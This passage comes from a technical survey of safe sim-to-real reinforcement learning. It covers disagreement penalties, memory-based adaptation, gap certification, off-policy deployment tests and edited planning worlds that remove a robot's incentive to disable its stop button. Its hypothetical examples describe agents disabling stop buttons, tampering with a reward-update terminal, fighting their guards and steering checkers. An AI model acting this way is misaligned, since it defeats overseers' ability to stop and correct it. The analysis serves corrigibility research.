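With a discount factor of 0.9, ending up in the busy area has a total cost of 9, so route A has a cost of 4.95 in the simulators and 5.4 in reality. If the limit is 4.95, training selects route A because it earns more reward, and the real robot exceeds the limit. Route B would have stayed within it. This can happen however small the simulators' error is, because the best policy's cost in the simulators is already at the limit.

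Widening the ranges doesn't necessarily help either. SPiDR trained a simulated race car with one throttle parameter drawn from 0.4 to 0.6, and then from progressively wider ranges, up to 0.1 to 0.9. The car exceeded its safety limit in testing whichever range it was trained on. The training simulator left out the forces between the tires and the ground, which the test simulator included, and varying the throttle parameter can't make up for that omission.

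### Adding disagreement to the safety cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and changes only the cost the program records. At each step of a simulated run, the program also uses n other randomized simulators to predict the next state from the current state and action. It calculates the variance of each coordinate (position, speed, joint angle and so on) across these predictions and adds the variances up to get v. It then records a cost of c + λv, where c is the ordinary safety cost and λ is a weight the designers choose. For example, if three simulators predict robot positions of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 meters, the variance is about 0.007, and with λ = 10 this adds 0.07 to the step's cost. Because the policy has to keep its cost within a limit, it learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ.

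Those situations are often dangerous in themselves. v rose sharply when a four-legged robot stumbled or flipped over. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, v was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the motor pushed hard, because a tiny difference then determines which way the pole falls.

The theory behind the penalty resembles the simulation lemma but measures errors by distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the first into the second. A simulator that always puts a robot 1 mm from its true position has a Wasserstein error of 1 mm, while its total variation error would be 1, the maximum. Let D be the Wasserstein error at a given state and action, and let L be the most that the policy's expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The SPiDR researchers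 proved that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average D,

where the last average runs over the states that the policy visits in the simulators. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 per meter and an average error of 1 mm, the last term is 0.099. That alone would nearly use up a limit of 0.1.

Therefore, if each step's penalty is at least γLD, a policy that meets its limit in the simulators also meets it in reality. The penalty is one way to satisfy the one-sided cost condition, under which the model never understates danger. The paper's theorem uses a penalty larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is also safe but more cautious than this argument requires.

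The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included, and that expected future cost changes smoothly with the state. The second assumption is doubtful near a cliff edge, where a few centimeters decide whether the robot falls. The larger difficulty is that nobody can calculate L or D without data from the real system. The researchers therefore replace the true error with the disagreement v, and they proved that with high probability

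largest D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

Here ε measures how far reality and the individual simulators are from the randomized mixture, and the C's are constants. The last two terms shrink as designers compare more simulators, but the ε term does not. The proof also requires a bounded state space and a minimum spread in the predictions. The minimum spread rules out the case where all the simulators make the same wrong predictions.

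Deliberate edits usually fall into that excluded case. If designers remove the stop button's effect from every simulator, the simulators make the same predictions about what happens after a press, so v doesn't detect the problem. If they leave the button active in some simulators, the predictions after a press differ, so the robot incurs a penalty for working that it can avoid by disabling the button. This gives the robot a new reason to disable the button, as the pessimistic models discussed earlier did.

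### How well the penalty works

SPiDR first tested policies in simulators that differed from the training simulators. On all six tasks, policies trained with the disagreement penalty met the safety limit, while those trained with plain randomization or in a single simulator exceeded it. In the three tasks where SPiDR varied the number of simulators compared at each step, eight or more were enough to meet the limit. Training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than plain randomization.

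The next tests used two real machines: a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed speed commands and incurred a cost whenever a joint came close to the end of its range. Each policy ran five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. Both machines stayed within their limits with the penalty but went far over them with plain randomization, although the plain-randomization policies had met the limits in simulation. The penalty also improved the car's task performance, because the more cautious policies drove more slowly and overshot the target less. On the Go1, performance fell by about as much as it did with plain randomization.

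The result for the car is encouraging because the penalty on disagreement worked even though all the training simulators left out tire forces, so disagreement between them could not measure that error directly. The penalty presumably worked because the simulators disagreed most during fast driving, when tire forces also matter most. Other omitted effects may not matter most where the simulators disagree, so the penalty may not protect against them.

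A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. In tests on the car, this reduced the violations but did not end them, even with a training limit of zero, which the training method failed to meet. A stricter limit also imposes the same caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate.

The researchers recommend starting on the real robot with a large value of the weight λ and lowering it until the real cost comes close to the limit. The first run is then safe only if the starting value is large enough, which the designers have to judge from what they know about the simulator. Lowering λ afterwards improves performance but requires real runs. Five or ten runs give only a rough estimate of the expected cost, especially if the worst events are rare, and statistical tests before deployment would need many more.

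### Memory and adjusting caution at deployment

So far the policies have chosen each action from the current state alone, which is a handicap when the right action depends on which simulator the policy is in. A car may do best to brake hard on a dry road and gently on ice, even if its position and speed are the same. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, proved a simple result about such cases. Suppose the better action is worth at least δ more than the other one in each environment. A policy without memory that brakes hard with probability p loses at least (1 − p)δ on the dry road and at least pδ on the ice. The larger of these losses is at least δ/2, however long the policy is trained.

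A policy with memory can do better, because it can infer how slippery the road is from the last few seconds of driving. SPiDR also notes that the best policy under domain randomization may need to depend on the past, and refers to a theoretical analysis of randomization by Chen and colleagues (2022). It uses policies without memory for simplicity and states that its results extend to policies with memory.

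Han and Feng combine memory with a level of caution that changes after deployment. A neural network called an encoder summarizes recent transitions as a few numbers that describe the current environment, and the policy uses these numbers to choose actions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. Two other networks predict the whole range of possible future rewards and costs, so the method can account for bad outcomes separately from the average.

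At first the encoder has processed few transitions, so the system judges actions by their worst outcomes. Suppose an action leads to costs of 0, 0, 0 and 4 with equal probability, and the limit is 2. The average cost is 1, so a risk-neutral policy accepts the action. For a policy that considers only the worst quarter of outcomes, the expected cost is 4, which exceeds the limit, so it searches for a safer action. As more transitions come in, the system includes more of the ordinary outcomes and becomes less cautious. It adjusts without changing the networks' weights, and in the driving task each adjustment took less than 10 milliseconds.

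Han and Feng proved that without the extra caution, the expected cost is at most b + Lε(N), where b is the cost limit, ε(N) is the expected error in the encoder's description after N transitions, and L is how fast the cost can change with that description. If L is 4 and the error is 0.25, the policy may exceed its limit by 1. The limit holds if the extra caution lowers the expected cost by at least Lε(N). They also proved that a suitable level of caution exists once N is large enough, so the guarantee doesn't cover the earliest steps. For those, the system relies on values the designers measured in simulation.

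The proofs assume that the real environment falls within the training distribution, and that the policy already meets its limit across the training environments when the encoder represents them correctly. The tests included environments outside the training distribution. In a navigation task, for example, the robot's mass was up to 1.5 times normal in training and up to twice normal in testing. All the tests took place in simulators, so there is no hardware evidence yet.

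The table compares the method with four others on the navigation task (cost limit 10) and a driving task (cost limit 20). In adversarial training, the policy practices with deliberately harmful errors in its observations.

| Training method | Navigation: cost in training | Navigation: cost at deployment | Navigation: reward at deployment | Driving: cost at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
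| Plain randomization | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial training | 9.8 | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 |
| Disagreement penalty | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 |
| Memory and adjustable caution | 9.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 |

All five methods met the navigation limit in training, so the training cost did not show which policies would be unsafe. Plain randomization did slightly worse than a single simulator at navigation, although it helped a good deal with driving. The disagreement penalty came much closer to the navigation limit but still exceeded it, whereas it had met the limit on the same task in the SPiDR tests. Those earlier tests were easier because they raised the robot's mass by at most 5%. The two safest navigation policies earned about half as much reward as plain randomization.

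Another test by Han and Feng gives direct evidence that the system identifies its environment. They removed the adjustable caution and kept the encoder. The navigation cost averaged 10.1, starting above the limit and falling as the encoder collected more transitions. The policy's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from what the encoder had learned about the environment.

### How memory can undo an alteration

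A policy's ability to identify its environment is useful when friction or mass varies, but it is a problem when the designers want to hide something from the policy. Without memory, the robot whose stop button works in 20% of its simulators can't tell those simulators from the rest. It therefore compares average values, which are 9.1 for doing its job and 9 for disabling the button, and does its job.

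Suppose that an active button's safety circuit makes the motors respond slightly more slowly, and that the robot drives a short way before its ten steps begin. A policy with memory can notice the delay. It can then work in the simulators where the button does nothing, earning 10, and disable the button where it is active, earning 9. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is higher than 9.1, so training selects this policy. The real robot's motors are slow, so the policy disables the button the first time it is deployed. It needs no further training because it learned in simulation to recognize an active button, the situation that the designers had tried to make unimportant.

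The designers could forbid memory, but they would lose its benefits, and the ban might not work. Jakobi points out that a controller can in principle use something outside itself to remember. For instance, a robot that notices a delay might drive closer to one wall, so that its position records the delay.

A better approach is to keep the button's effect fixed and vary the cues. If the button does nothing in every simulator, the policy never gains by disabling it, whatever it remembers. If the designers also vary the motor delay independently, the policy will have practiced with slow motors and a button that has no effect, so slow motors on the real robot will be familiar. Randomizing the delay would be less effective if the button worked in some simulators, because the policy might find another cue that the button works.

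This protects the button only against evidence the designers thought of. A real robot may see its overseers stop another robot, or find in its own records that it stood still for an hour after a press. An encoder like the one Han and Feng use would receive such a record as ordinary input. No simulator in which the button does nothing could have produced that record, so training has not determined how the policy will respond to it.

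## How is the gap between simulation and reality measured and certified?

Training alone can't show how a policy will behave in conditions its simulator never produced, so developers have to measure the gap between simulation and reality. They can compare simulated and real scores across several policies, bound the difference between the model and the real system at every state, or test a single policy on real data before deployment. The choice of method matters because a simulator can rank policies correctly and still give a very wrong estimate of how often any of them causes harm.

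### Comparing scores across policies

Predictivity is the correlation between a group of policies' scores in simulation and their scores in reality. Kadian and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for judging simulators of indoor navigation robots. Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relationship.

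A high correlation between simulated and real scores helps a developer choose between policies, but it doesn't show how close the two sets of scores are. Suppose three policies break a safety rule in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs, and in 11%, 12% and 13% of real ones. The correlation is 1, but if the limit is 5%, every policy passes in simulation and fails in reality.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, found that comparisons between policies carried over from simulation to the real robot, but every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The outcomes of matching episodes in simulation and reality agreed in 56% to 91% of cases. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real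 plastic bin was much lighter and easier to push away.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of safety in simulation and reality. It tested three policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The arm performed household tasks with separate safety rules, such as fetching an item from crowded tableware without toppling anything. Each policy had 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each of four matched settings. Across the resulting 12 pairs of scores, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for success without a safety violation, and 0.09 for the violation rate.

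The simulator predicted which policy would complete more tasks safely, but not which would break the rules more often. When it ranked two policies by violation rate, the order held on the real robot in only two of six cases. Individual accidents did recur, though. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real arm.

A violation rate is hard to predict because it combines how often the policy touches the objects with how often it breaks a rule once it does. Extra training on safe demonstrations made one policy touch the objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, but break a rule in only 21% of those runs, down from 54%. Its overall violation rate therefore fell only from about 22% to 18%. Another policy's overall rate rose from 17% to 37%, even though it broke rules less often when it touched the objects. Policies without this training appeared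 safe in about 80% of runs, but in at least half of those runs they never touched the objects.

The figure of 0.09 is uncertain. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. The measured rates also vary by chance. If a policy's true violation rate is 10%, the rate measured in 30 runs will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The result therefore gives developers no reason to assume that simulators can predict violation rates, though it doesn't prove that they can't.

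Large differences in safety can carry over from simulation to reality. *OopsieVerse* (2026) compared two ways of training a policy in simulation to shelve a cereal box or pour water. On a real arm, policies trained without information about damage behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, compared with 15% for policies trained with the simulator's damage signals, which also completed slightly more tasks. Each percentage is based on 20 trials, checked for breakage, spills and unsafe contact. Three unsafe trials in 20 are compatible with a true rate as high as 34%, so the evidence that safety improved is much stronger than the evidence that the unsafe rate is 15%.

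When a model is deliberately altered, a poor correlation with reality can be a sign that the edit worked. In the stop-button example, working ranks above disabling the button in the altered model but below it in reality, so the correlation is −1 even though the edit did what the designers wanted. Designers should therefore measure predictivity on outcomes the edit was not supposed to change.

### Testing policies in a video model

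Physical safety tests can damage the robot or hurt someone, and building a conventional simulator for every hazardous scene takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model instead. The team trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will show if the robot makes a given sequence of movements. A policy can then act inside the generated video, choosing its next movements from the predicted images.

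The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their real success rates. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, which would have been wrong here.

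To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large toy as a distraction, or introduce a new object to handle. It then rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, a rough figure because there were only four kinds of change. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush into a bowl, it reached for a banana.

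These correlations concern task success. To assess safety, the team searched for examples of dangerous behavior by generating scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The team used a language model to filter out scenes unless the danger depended on both the image and the request. The policies behaved unsafely in some of the resulting videos, and the team reproduced examples on the real robot.

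Such a search is useful because each reproduced example reveals a real fault before anyone gets hurt. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since video models can mispredict which failures occur and may never generate a given accident.

### Bounding the gap at every state

A correlation summarizes whole runs. A gap function γ(x, u) instead limits the model's error for a single step, at every state x and control input u:

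|f_real(x, u) − f_model(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here f gives the next state, and each coordinate of the state has its own limit. The simulation lemma uses one worst-case error for the whole model, while a gap function can be small on an open floor and large on a slippery patch.

Engineers use the function to design a controller, their usual word for a policy. They assume the next state could be any point within γ of the model's prediction and look for a controller that is safe for all of them. If the model predicts that a robot will stop 20 cm from an obstacle and γ is 5 cm, the robot will stop at least 15 cm away. If γ is 25 cm, the controller has to use a different movement.

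Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure the error on a grid of states because nobody can measure it at every state. From each grid point they run the model and the system for one step and record the difference. They then train a neural network to output an upper bound that is as low as possible while staying above every recorded difference. To cover the states between grid points, they assume that the difference changes by at most a fixed amount, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. They add to the bound the largest change this allows between any state and its nearest grid point.

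That addition can be large. For a wheeled robot in a 3-by-3 square, it is about 0.2 per step, while the network's own bound was at most 0.11. Halving the grid spacing would halve the addition but require 16 times as many measurements, because this robot has two state coordinates and two inputs. Collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half. A seven-jointed arm has 14 state coordinates, an angle and a speed for each joint, so a grid with only ten values per coordinate would have 100 trillion points.

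In the test, a controller designed from the model alone drove the wheeled robot into an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function steered it safely to the target. The method also kept a pendulum within its permitted range, which a controller without the gap function did not do.

This version assumes that the same input in the same state always has the same result. With an earlier gap function that made the same assumption, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs because its movements varied at random. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) allow for this random variation by bounding the distance between the model's prediction and the system's average next state. They estimate the average from 1,000 repetitions at each grid point. They limit the estimate's error with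 Chebyshev's inequality, by which the average of n repetitions is off by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²n), where M is an upper limit on the variance.

With the new controller, the TurtleBot had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position. The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee for this robot and 93.8% for a pendulum. The 95.95% figure calls for caution because the variance limits and tolerances listed for the TurtleBot give only about 57% in the paper's formula. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time, but the bound must hold at every point along the controlled system's path.

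The guarantee covers only the average trajectory. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half the right, the average trajectory goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence about individual runs than the theorem is.

In both papers, the "real" system was a detailed simulator (Gazebo for the wheeled robots and PyBullet for the pendulums). The certificates bound the gap between a simple model and that simulator. They do not cover the additional gap between the simulator and a physical robot, and the researchers leave measuring it to future work.

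A gap function, like a pessimistic model, can undo a deliberate edit. A correct γ is large after the stop button is pressed, so a controller that must reach its target for every next state within γ will disable the button first if it can. The designers could exclude button presses from the gap function, but then the certificate wouldn't cover them.

### Testing a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a deployment test whose guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. It assumes that a safe baseline policy already operates in the real system and that developers want to replace it with a candidate trained in simulation. Trying out the candidate could cause the harm they want to prevent, so Dejavu estimates the candidate's safety cost from the baseline's logs.

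Off-policy evaluation estimates a candidate policy's expected cost by reweighting logs collected under a baseline policy. Suppose a delivery robot's baseline policy waits at a crossing 80% of the time and drives on 20% of the time, while the candidate waits 40% and drives on 60%. Each log's weight is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the baseline's, so logs of driving on get 0.6/0.2 = 3 and logs of waiting get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If driving on has an average cost of 0.1 and waiting has none, the reweighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is the candidate's expected cost even though that policy has never controlled the robot.

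The weights multiply across the decisions in a run. Ten decisions, each with a weight of 3, give a combined weight of 59,049, so a single log could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore penalizes candidates during training for departing from the baseline and caps the combined weight at about 2.7.

Reweighting fails for actions that the baseline never takes, because computing their weight would mean dividing by zero and the logs contain no record of their effects. Suppose the baseline always leaves the stop button alone and the candidate disables it 30% of the time. Every log gets a weight of 0.7, and the estimate leaves out the harm from disabling the button, however many logs the developers collect. They can at least detect the problem, because the average weight should be 1 and here it is 0.7.

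The next step is to decide whether the logs are sufficient. If developers repeat an ordinary statistical test after each new batch and stop as soon as it passes, they will approve too many unsafe policies. Dejavu avoids this with a betting scheme. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. With the cost of each log scaled to a number Y between 0 and 1, and the limit scaled to m in the same way, each log multiplies the capital by

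1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the stake, chosen before the log is examined. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets don't make money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Developers can therefore check after every batch and approve the candidate once the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of approving an unsafe one.

For example, with m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a log with zero cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 62 such logs in a row are enough to approve the candidate. A log with the maximum cost multiplies the capital by 0.55, which cancels the gain from about 12 zero-cost logs. A candidate close to the limit takes longer to approve. When costs vary a lot between logs, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of logs needed.

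Developers who keep updating a policy run many such tests, and each adds to the risk of deploying an unsafe policy. Dejavu divides an overall risk limit among the tests, and if a candidate is approved, its share carries over to the next test. The experiments aimed to keep the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy below 10%, including a 2.5% risk that the initial policy was unsafe.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks, each with a training simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. Each task had a limit on the discounted total cost.

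| Task | Costs 1 per step | How the test environment differed from the training simulator | Cost limit | Average weight after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, up to 20% less damping | 5 | 0.80 |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard zone | Motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, commands delayed by one step | 8 | 0.92 |
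| Frozen lake | Standing on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 1.4 | 0.98 |

Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its allowance for unsafe deployments. It also earned more reward than the two other safe methods, SPiDR and an older test-based method that barely improved on the initial policy. A method that learned directly in the test environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. Dejavu's main drawback was the amount of data it needed, which on the running task averaged 9.6 million steps from the test environment, or nearly 10,000 episodes.

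The experiments don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The guarantee assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, but then the average weights in the table would all be 1. Capping makes the estimated cost too low. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the estimate could in the worst case understate the discounted cost by about 20, four times the limit. The good results are therefore experimental evidence for the method, not a consequence of the theorem. The "real" environments were again simulators, and the theory assumes that conditions stay the same after deployment.

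### How many trials a rare harm requires

If a policy has probability p of causing harm in each independent real trial, the chance that it completes n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. The bound is 26% after ten trials without harm and 1% after 300. Showing with the same confidence that harm occurs in at most one trial in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without harm, or 250 hours at five minutes each. If one trial causes harm, the total required rises to about 4,700.

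A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true harm rate is one in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean trials, and the test will cause three harms on average. With a true rate of one in 10,000, it still fails about a quarter of the time.

The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions in which the policy will be used. A thousand runs from one starting position, as in the TurtleBot test, bound the collision rate at about 0.3% for that position only. Simulated trials are easy to run, but they measure the rate of harm in the simulator, the measure that transferred worst in the comparison by Peng and colleagues.

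Reweighted logs come from the baseline's normal operation, but the test needs more of them. Dejavu has to allow for weights of up to 2.7, and it bets at most half of what the rules permit. It would therefore need at least 2.7 × 2 × 3,000, or about 16,000, harm-free logs to show at the same confidence that harm occurs in at most one run in 1,000.

### When task success transfers and safety does not

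Even thousands of successful trials are weak evidence of safety if developers record only whether the robot completed its task. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of robotic manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that a policy may still succeed at its task on real hardware when a safety assumption from the simulator no longer holds. A robot may place objects as accurately as it did in simulation but press too hard on them. It may still avoid collisions but no longer have enough room to recover from a mistake, or its safety monitor may intervene too late.

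Small differences in friction or force control are enough to cause such failures, so developers have to measure the quantity the safety assumption is about. For contact force, one method in the survey counts a trial as failed if the force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row, even if the robot completes the task. For a stop button, developers have to press it while the real robot is working and check that the robot stops safely. They also have to check that the robot leaves the button within reach.

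## How can an altered model remove an unwanted incentive?

A stop button that works in every test is still at risk if the agent would get more reward without it, because tests only show what the agent did on particular occasions. The incentive to disable the button comes from how the agent chooses its actions, so designers can try to remove it when they build the agent. Holtman's counterfactual planning is a useful starting point because it separates what the agent learns from what its designers have edited.

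### From observations to actions

Holtman's agents keep learning while they act. At each time step, an agent does the following:

1. It adds the latest transition to its record: the previous state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. A learning algorithm turns the whole record into a prediction function L, which gives the probability of each next state for any state and action.
3. The agent's software builds a planning world, which starts in the current state, uses L to generate later states and scores them with a reward function. The designers have decided in advance how these parts connect, and they make their edits here.
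4. The software searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward in the planning world.
5. The agent performs that policy's first action in the learning world, where it really acts, and then starts again.

Holtman calls the learning "reasonable" if L eventually approximates the true dynamics closely enough for the application. This standard doesn't involve the reward function, so the agent's learning can improve without any change to how its planning world is built.

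### Three edited agents

The simplest edit gives the planning world only N time steps, although the agent will run indefinitely. A factory robot that plans 60 one-minute steps ahead, for example, won't spend ten minutes building a tool whose benefits come only after two hours, because those benefits lie outside its planning world. Overseers have fewer long-term schemes to look for, and mistakes in how the reward function values the distant future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent. But the edit does little about harm within the horizon. In the earlier example with ten time steps, the robot disables its button once its planning horizon reaches four steps.

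Holtman's next agent has three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. The agent is in one of two modes, go or stop. In go mode it performs the action it has planned, and in stop mode it does nothing from then on. It switches permanently to stop if any of these conditions holds:

- Someone has pressed the stop button.
- The agent has run for more than T_max steps. This protects people who are no longer able to press the button.
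- The agent's expected total reward in the planning world exceeds a limit, U_max.

The last condition limits the agent's power. Holtman treats expected reward as a measure of how well the agent can achieve its goals, whether through intelligence or resources. If the agent suddenly finds a plan with a thousand times its usual expected reward, the interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step.

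The planning world contains none of these interlocks. If someone presses the button there, its state changes but the agent keeps working, which is why the robot with ten steps leaves its button alone. Omitting the interlocks also helps with the power limit. An agent that planned around the limit could gain by keeping its expected reward just below U_max, which would make the measurement useless.

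This design also avoids the problem that more data can undo a deliberate error in a model, because L doesn't have to be wrong. The button works inside the agent by replacing its planned action with "do nothing", so the record after a press contains only null actions and their normal results. L can fit this record perfectly because it predicts what follows an action, not which action the agent will take. The false assumption that the agent will always keep choosing its own actions is in the structure of the planning world, which learning doesn't change.

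A button that cut the power to the motors would be different, because the record would show the robot choosing to drive but staying where it was. An accurate L would reproduce this effect in the planning world, and the robot would again have a reason to protect itself from the button.

Holtman's third agent has an input terminal through which its owners can replace its reward function. They may need to, because a first attempt is rarely right. In Holtman's example, the owners want to make people happy and start by rewarding the agent for each smiling person. When the agent discovers drugs that make people smile, they send a corrected function that doesn't count people on those drugs.

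The terminal is dangerous if the agent plans with an accurate model of it. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip, and the agent can use a time step either to make 10 clips or to tamper with the terminal by entering a new function that always gives a reward of 10^10000. With a discount factor γ, making clips is worth at most 10 + 10γ over two steps, while tampering is worth γ × 10^10000. Even with a 1% chance of success, tampering would be worth γ × 10^9998. Holtman concludes that such an agent would start a fight with the people guarding the terminal even if it expected to lose 99 times out of 100.

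The edited planning world applies the current reward function to every future step, whatever the terminal sends later. Entering the new function then earns no reward in the first step and no more than making clips would in the second, so the agent makes clips. If the owners send an update, the agent reads it at the next step and uses the updated function in its next planning world.

A drawback of this edit is that the agent never prepares for an update. If the owners announce that they will want staples tomorrow, it will still use up all the wire on paperclips today. The edit also covers only the terminal's signal, so indirect incentives remain. For example, a paperclip maker could use the terminal's metal as scrap.

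### A definition of indifference

Holtman defines indifference by a substitution. Take a planning world p and a variable X in it, and let U_p be the expected total reward that the agent plans to get. Then replace the rule that determines X with some other rule D, and call the resulting world q. The agent is indifferent to X if

U_p = U_q for every possible D.

In the robot example, X can be whether the overseers press the button. With the true model, the robot plans to disable the button and earn 9. It can earn 10 if the designers substitute the rule "nobody ever presses it", so it isn't indifferent to X. With the edited model, it plans to earn 10 whether the overseers press the button always, never or half the time.

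Designers don't have to try every rule, because the path rule for causal diagrams also guarantees indifference. If the agent's decisions can affect X but no path of arrows leads from a decision through X to a reward, the agent is indifferent to X. The first condition matters because an agent may care about something it can't affect, such as the weather.

The designer draws a diagram of the planning world, finds every path to a reward that runs through X, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path is left. For the input terminal, Holtman replaced the arrows from future signals to future rewards with arrows from the current signal to those rewards. Deleting all the rewards always removes the incentive, because it makes the agent indifferent to everything, but it also makes the agent useless. The difficulty is choosing edits that leave the agent good at its job.

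A remaining path makes an incentive possible but doesn't prove that the agent has one. Everitt and colleagues showed that it is possible by constructing an example where each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is 0. The score then equals the agent's original decision, so the agent needs to control every variable on the path to score 1. With other numbers, two effects may cancel exactly and leave the agent indifferent despite the path.

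### Would a clever agent learn to resist?

Holtman distinguishes two agents to answer the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually want to remove interlocks because they reduce the total reward it can collect. Only the agent in the planning world maximizes the reward function, and the interlocks don't reduce its reward because they don't exist there. The agent in the learning world performs the action that the planning produces. It can be described as a maximizer only if it is given a different reward function, such as 1 for each step in which it follows its own policy. Under that function, it is rational for the agent to stand still after someone presses the button.

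Holtman points out that this redescription would make any behavior rational, so it is a weak argument by itself. The reply is convincing because greater intelligence doesn't connect the button to the reward in this design. A better learner produces a more accurate L, and a better planner finds policies with higher rewards in the planning world. The agent could even learn to predict its own decisions from its record, but none of Holtman's agents uses such self-knowledge to build its planning world.

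The reply therefore works for agents that engineers build in this way. It applies much less to a neural network trained by trial and error, because nobody has written a separate planning step into it. Holtman suggests that engineers could in theory train such a network to imitate a counterfactual planner by rewarding it whenever it chose the planner's action, but warns that this might take impractically long.

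### Changing the reward instead of the model

Armstrong and O'Rourke's effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as if some event Z could never happen, can produce the same behavior with an accurate world model. In their example, a bet on a fair coin pays 1 for tails and costs 1,000 for heads. An ordinary agent declines because it would lose 499.5 on average. An agent that is certain of tails accepts. So does an agent that knows the coin is fair but receives the same reward c on heads whether or not it bets. For this agent, accepting is worth ½ + c/2 and declining is worth c/2, so the possible loss of 1,000 doesn't affect its choice.

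In general, the designers replace the reward R with

R′ = I_Z c + (1 − I_Z)R,

where I_Z is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Z has probability P, the expected value of R′ is

Pc + (1 − P) × (the expected value of R if Z doesn't happen).

When the agent can't affect P, the term Pc and the factor 1 − P are the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore depends only on how much R they earn when Z doesn't happen, which is also what an agent would maximize if it believed Z was impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if, at any point in a run, its probability is the same under every policy.

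One example is a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Half of the visitors are old enough, and the robot can judge this correctly from their looks two times in three. People check 1% of visitors, correct any wrong wristbands and fine the robot 1 for each mistake. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

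Now let Z be "nobody checks this visitor" and set c to 0, so that the robot's reward depends only on the visitors who are checked. If it gives a wristband to a checked visitor who looks too young, its reward is 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, an average of −1/3. Withholding the wristband gives an average reward of 0, so the robot withholds it. Checking one visitor in a hundred is then enough to make the robot act as if people checked everyone. But this works only because the robot can't affect who is checked. If it could, it would gain by directing the checkers toward visitors who look old enough, because it is rewarded only for checked visitors.

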